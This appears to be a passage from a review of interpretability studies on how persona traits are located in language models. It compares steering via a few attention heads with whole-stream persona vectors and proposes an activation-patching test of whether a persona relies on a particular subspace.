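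Steering the three heads also usually harmed coherence less than steering the whole stream. Izawa and colleagues compared how strongly each method could express or suppress a trait while the text stayed coherent. The three heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 comparisons in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama, where the exceptions were amplifying evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

This locates components rather than coordinates, because adding a fixed amount to three heads has the same immediate effect as adding one fixed vector to the stream, and that vector may have weight on every coordinate. The same was true of the persona neurons. The improvement suggests that the usual persona vector contains material that isn't needed for the trait, and that a vector built from these heads' outputs contains less of it.

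The heads do limit where their part of the persona can lie. Each head in Llama 3.1 8B has 128 outputs, so three heads can write to a subspace of at most 384 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions. Finding out how many of these dimensions a trait uses would require patching directions within that subspace. The researchers found such heads in several layers of two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B, so even the concentration in one layer may not be general.

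### Which experiments tested a subspace?

| Study | What the intervention changed | Did it test a subspace? |
|---|---|---|
| Poonia and Jain | Outputs of whole blocks and single heads | No |
| Xu | The whole activation vector at one token | No |
| Izawa and colleagues | Outputs of a few attention heads | No, although steering them amounts to adding one direction |
| Gilg and colleagues | One preference direction, by steering | Yes, of rank 1 |
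| Malik and ElSherief | 18 to 36 directions, by scaling | Yes |
| Nadaf | Four directions at each of three layers, by removal | Yes |

The last three show that changing a direction or subspace can change behaviour. Patching could test more directly whether the model uses that subspace to produce the persona on ordinary inputs.

One could take two persona descriptions of equal length, follow each with the same question, and patch every token position in one layer, because a single token carries little of the persona. Patching the whole state then has exactly the same effect as switching descriptions. Next, one could patch only the persona subspace, and then everything except that subspace.

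If the model relies on the subspace alone, patching it should have about the same effect as patching the whole state, and patching the rest of the state should have almost no effect. If both the subspace patch and the rest patch have sizeable positive effects, the persona also lies outside the subspace. If patching the subspace has a larger effect than patching the whole state, and patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction, the larger effect isn't evidence that the subspace is a better location. To extend the test to a fixed set of coordinates, one could patch k native coordinates, and then k coordinates after a random rotation.
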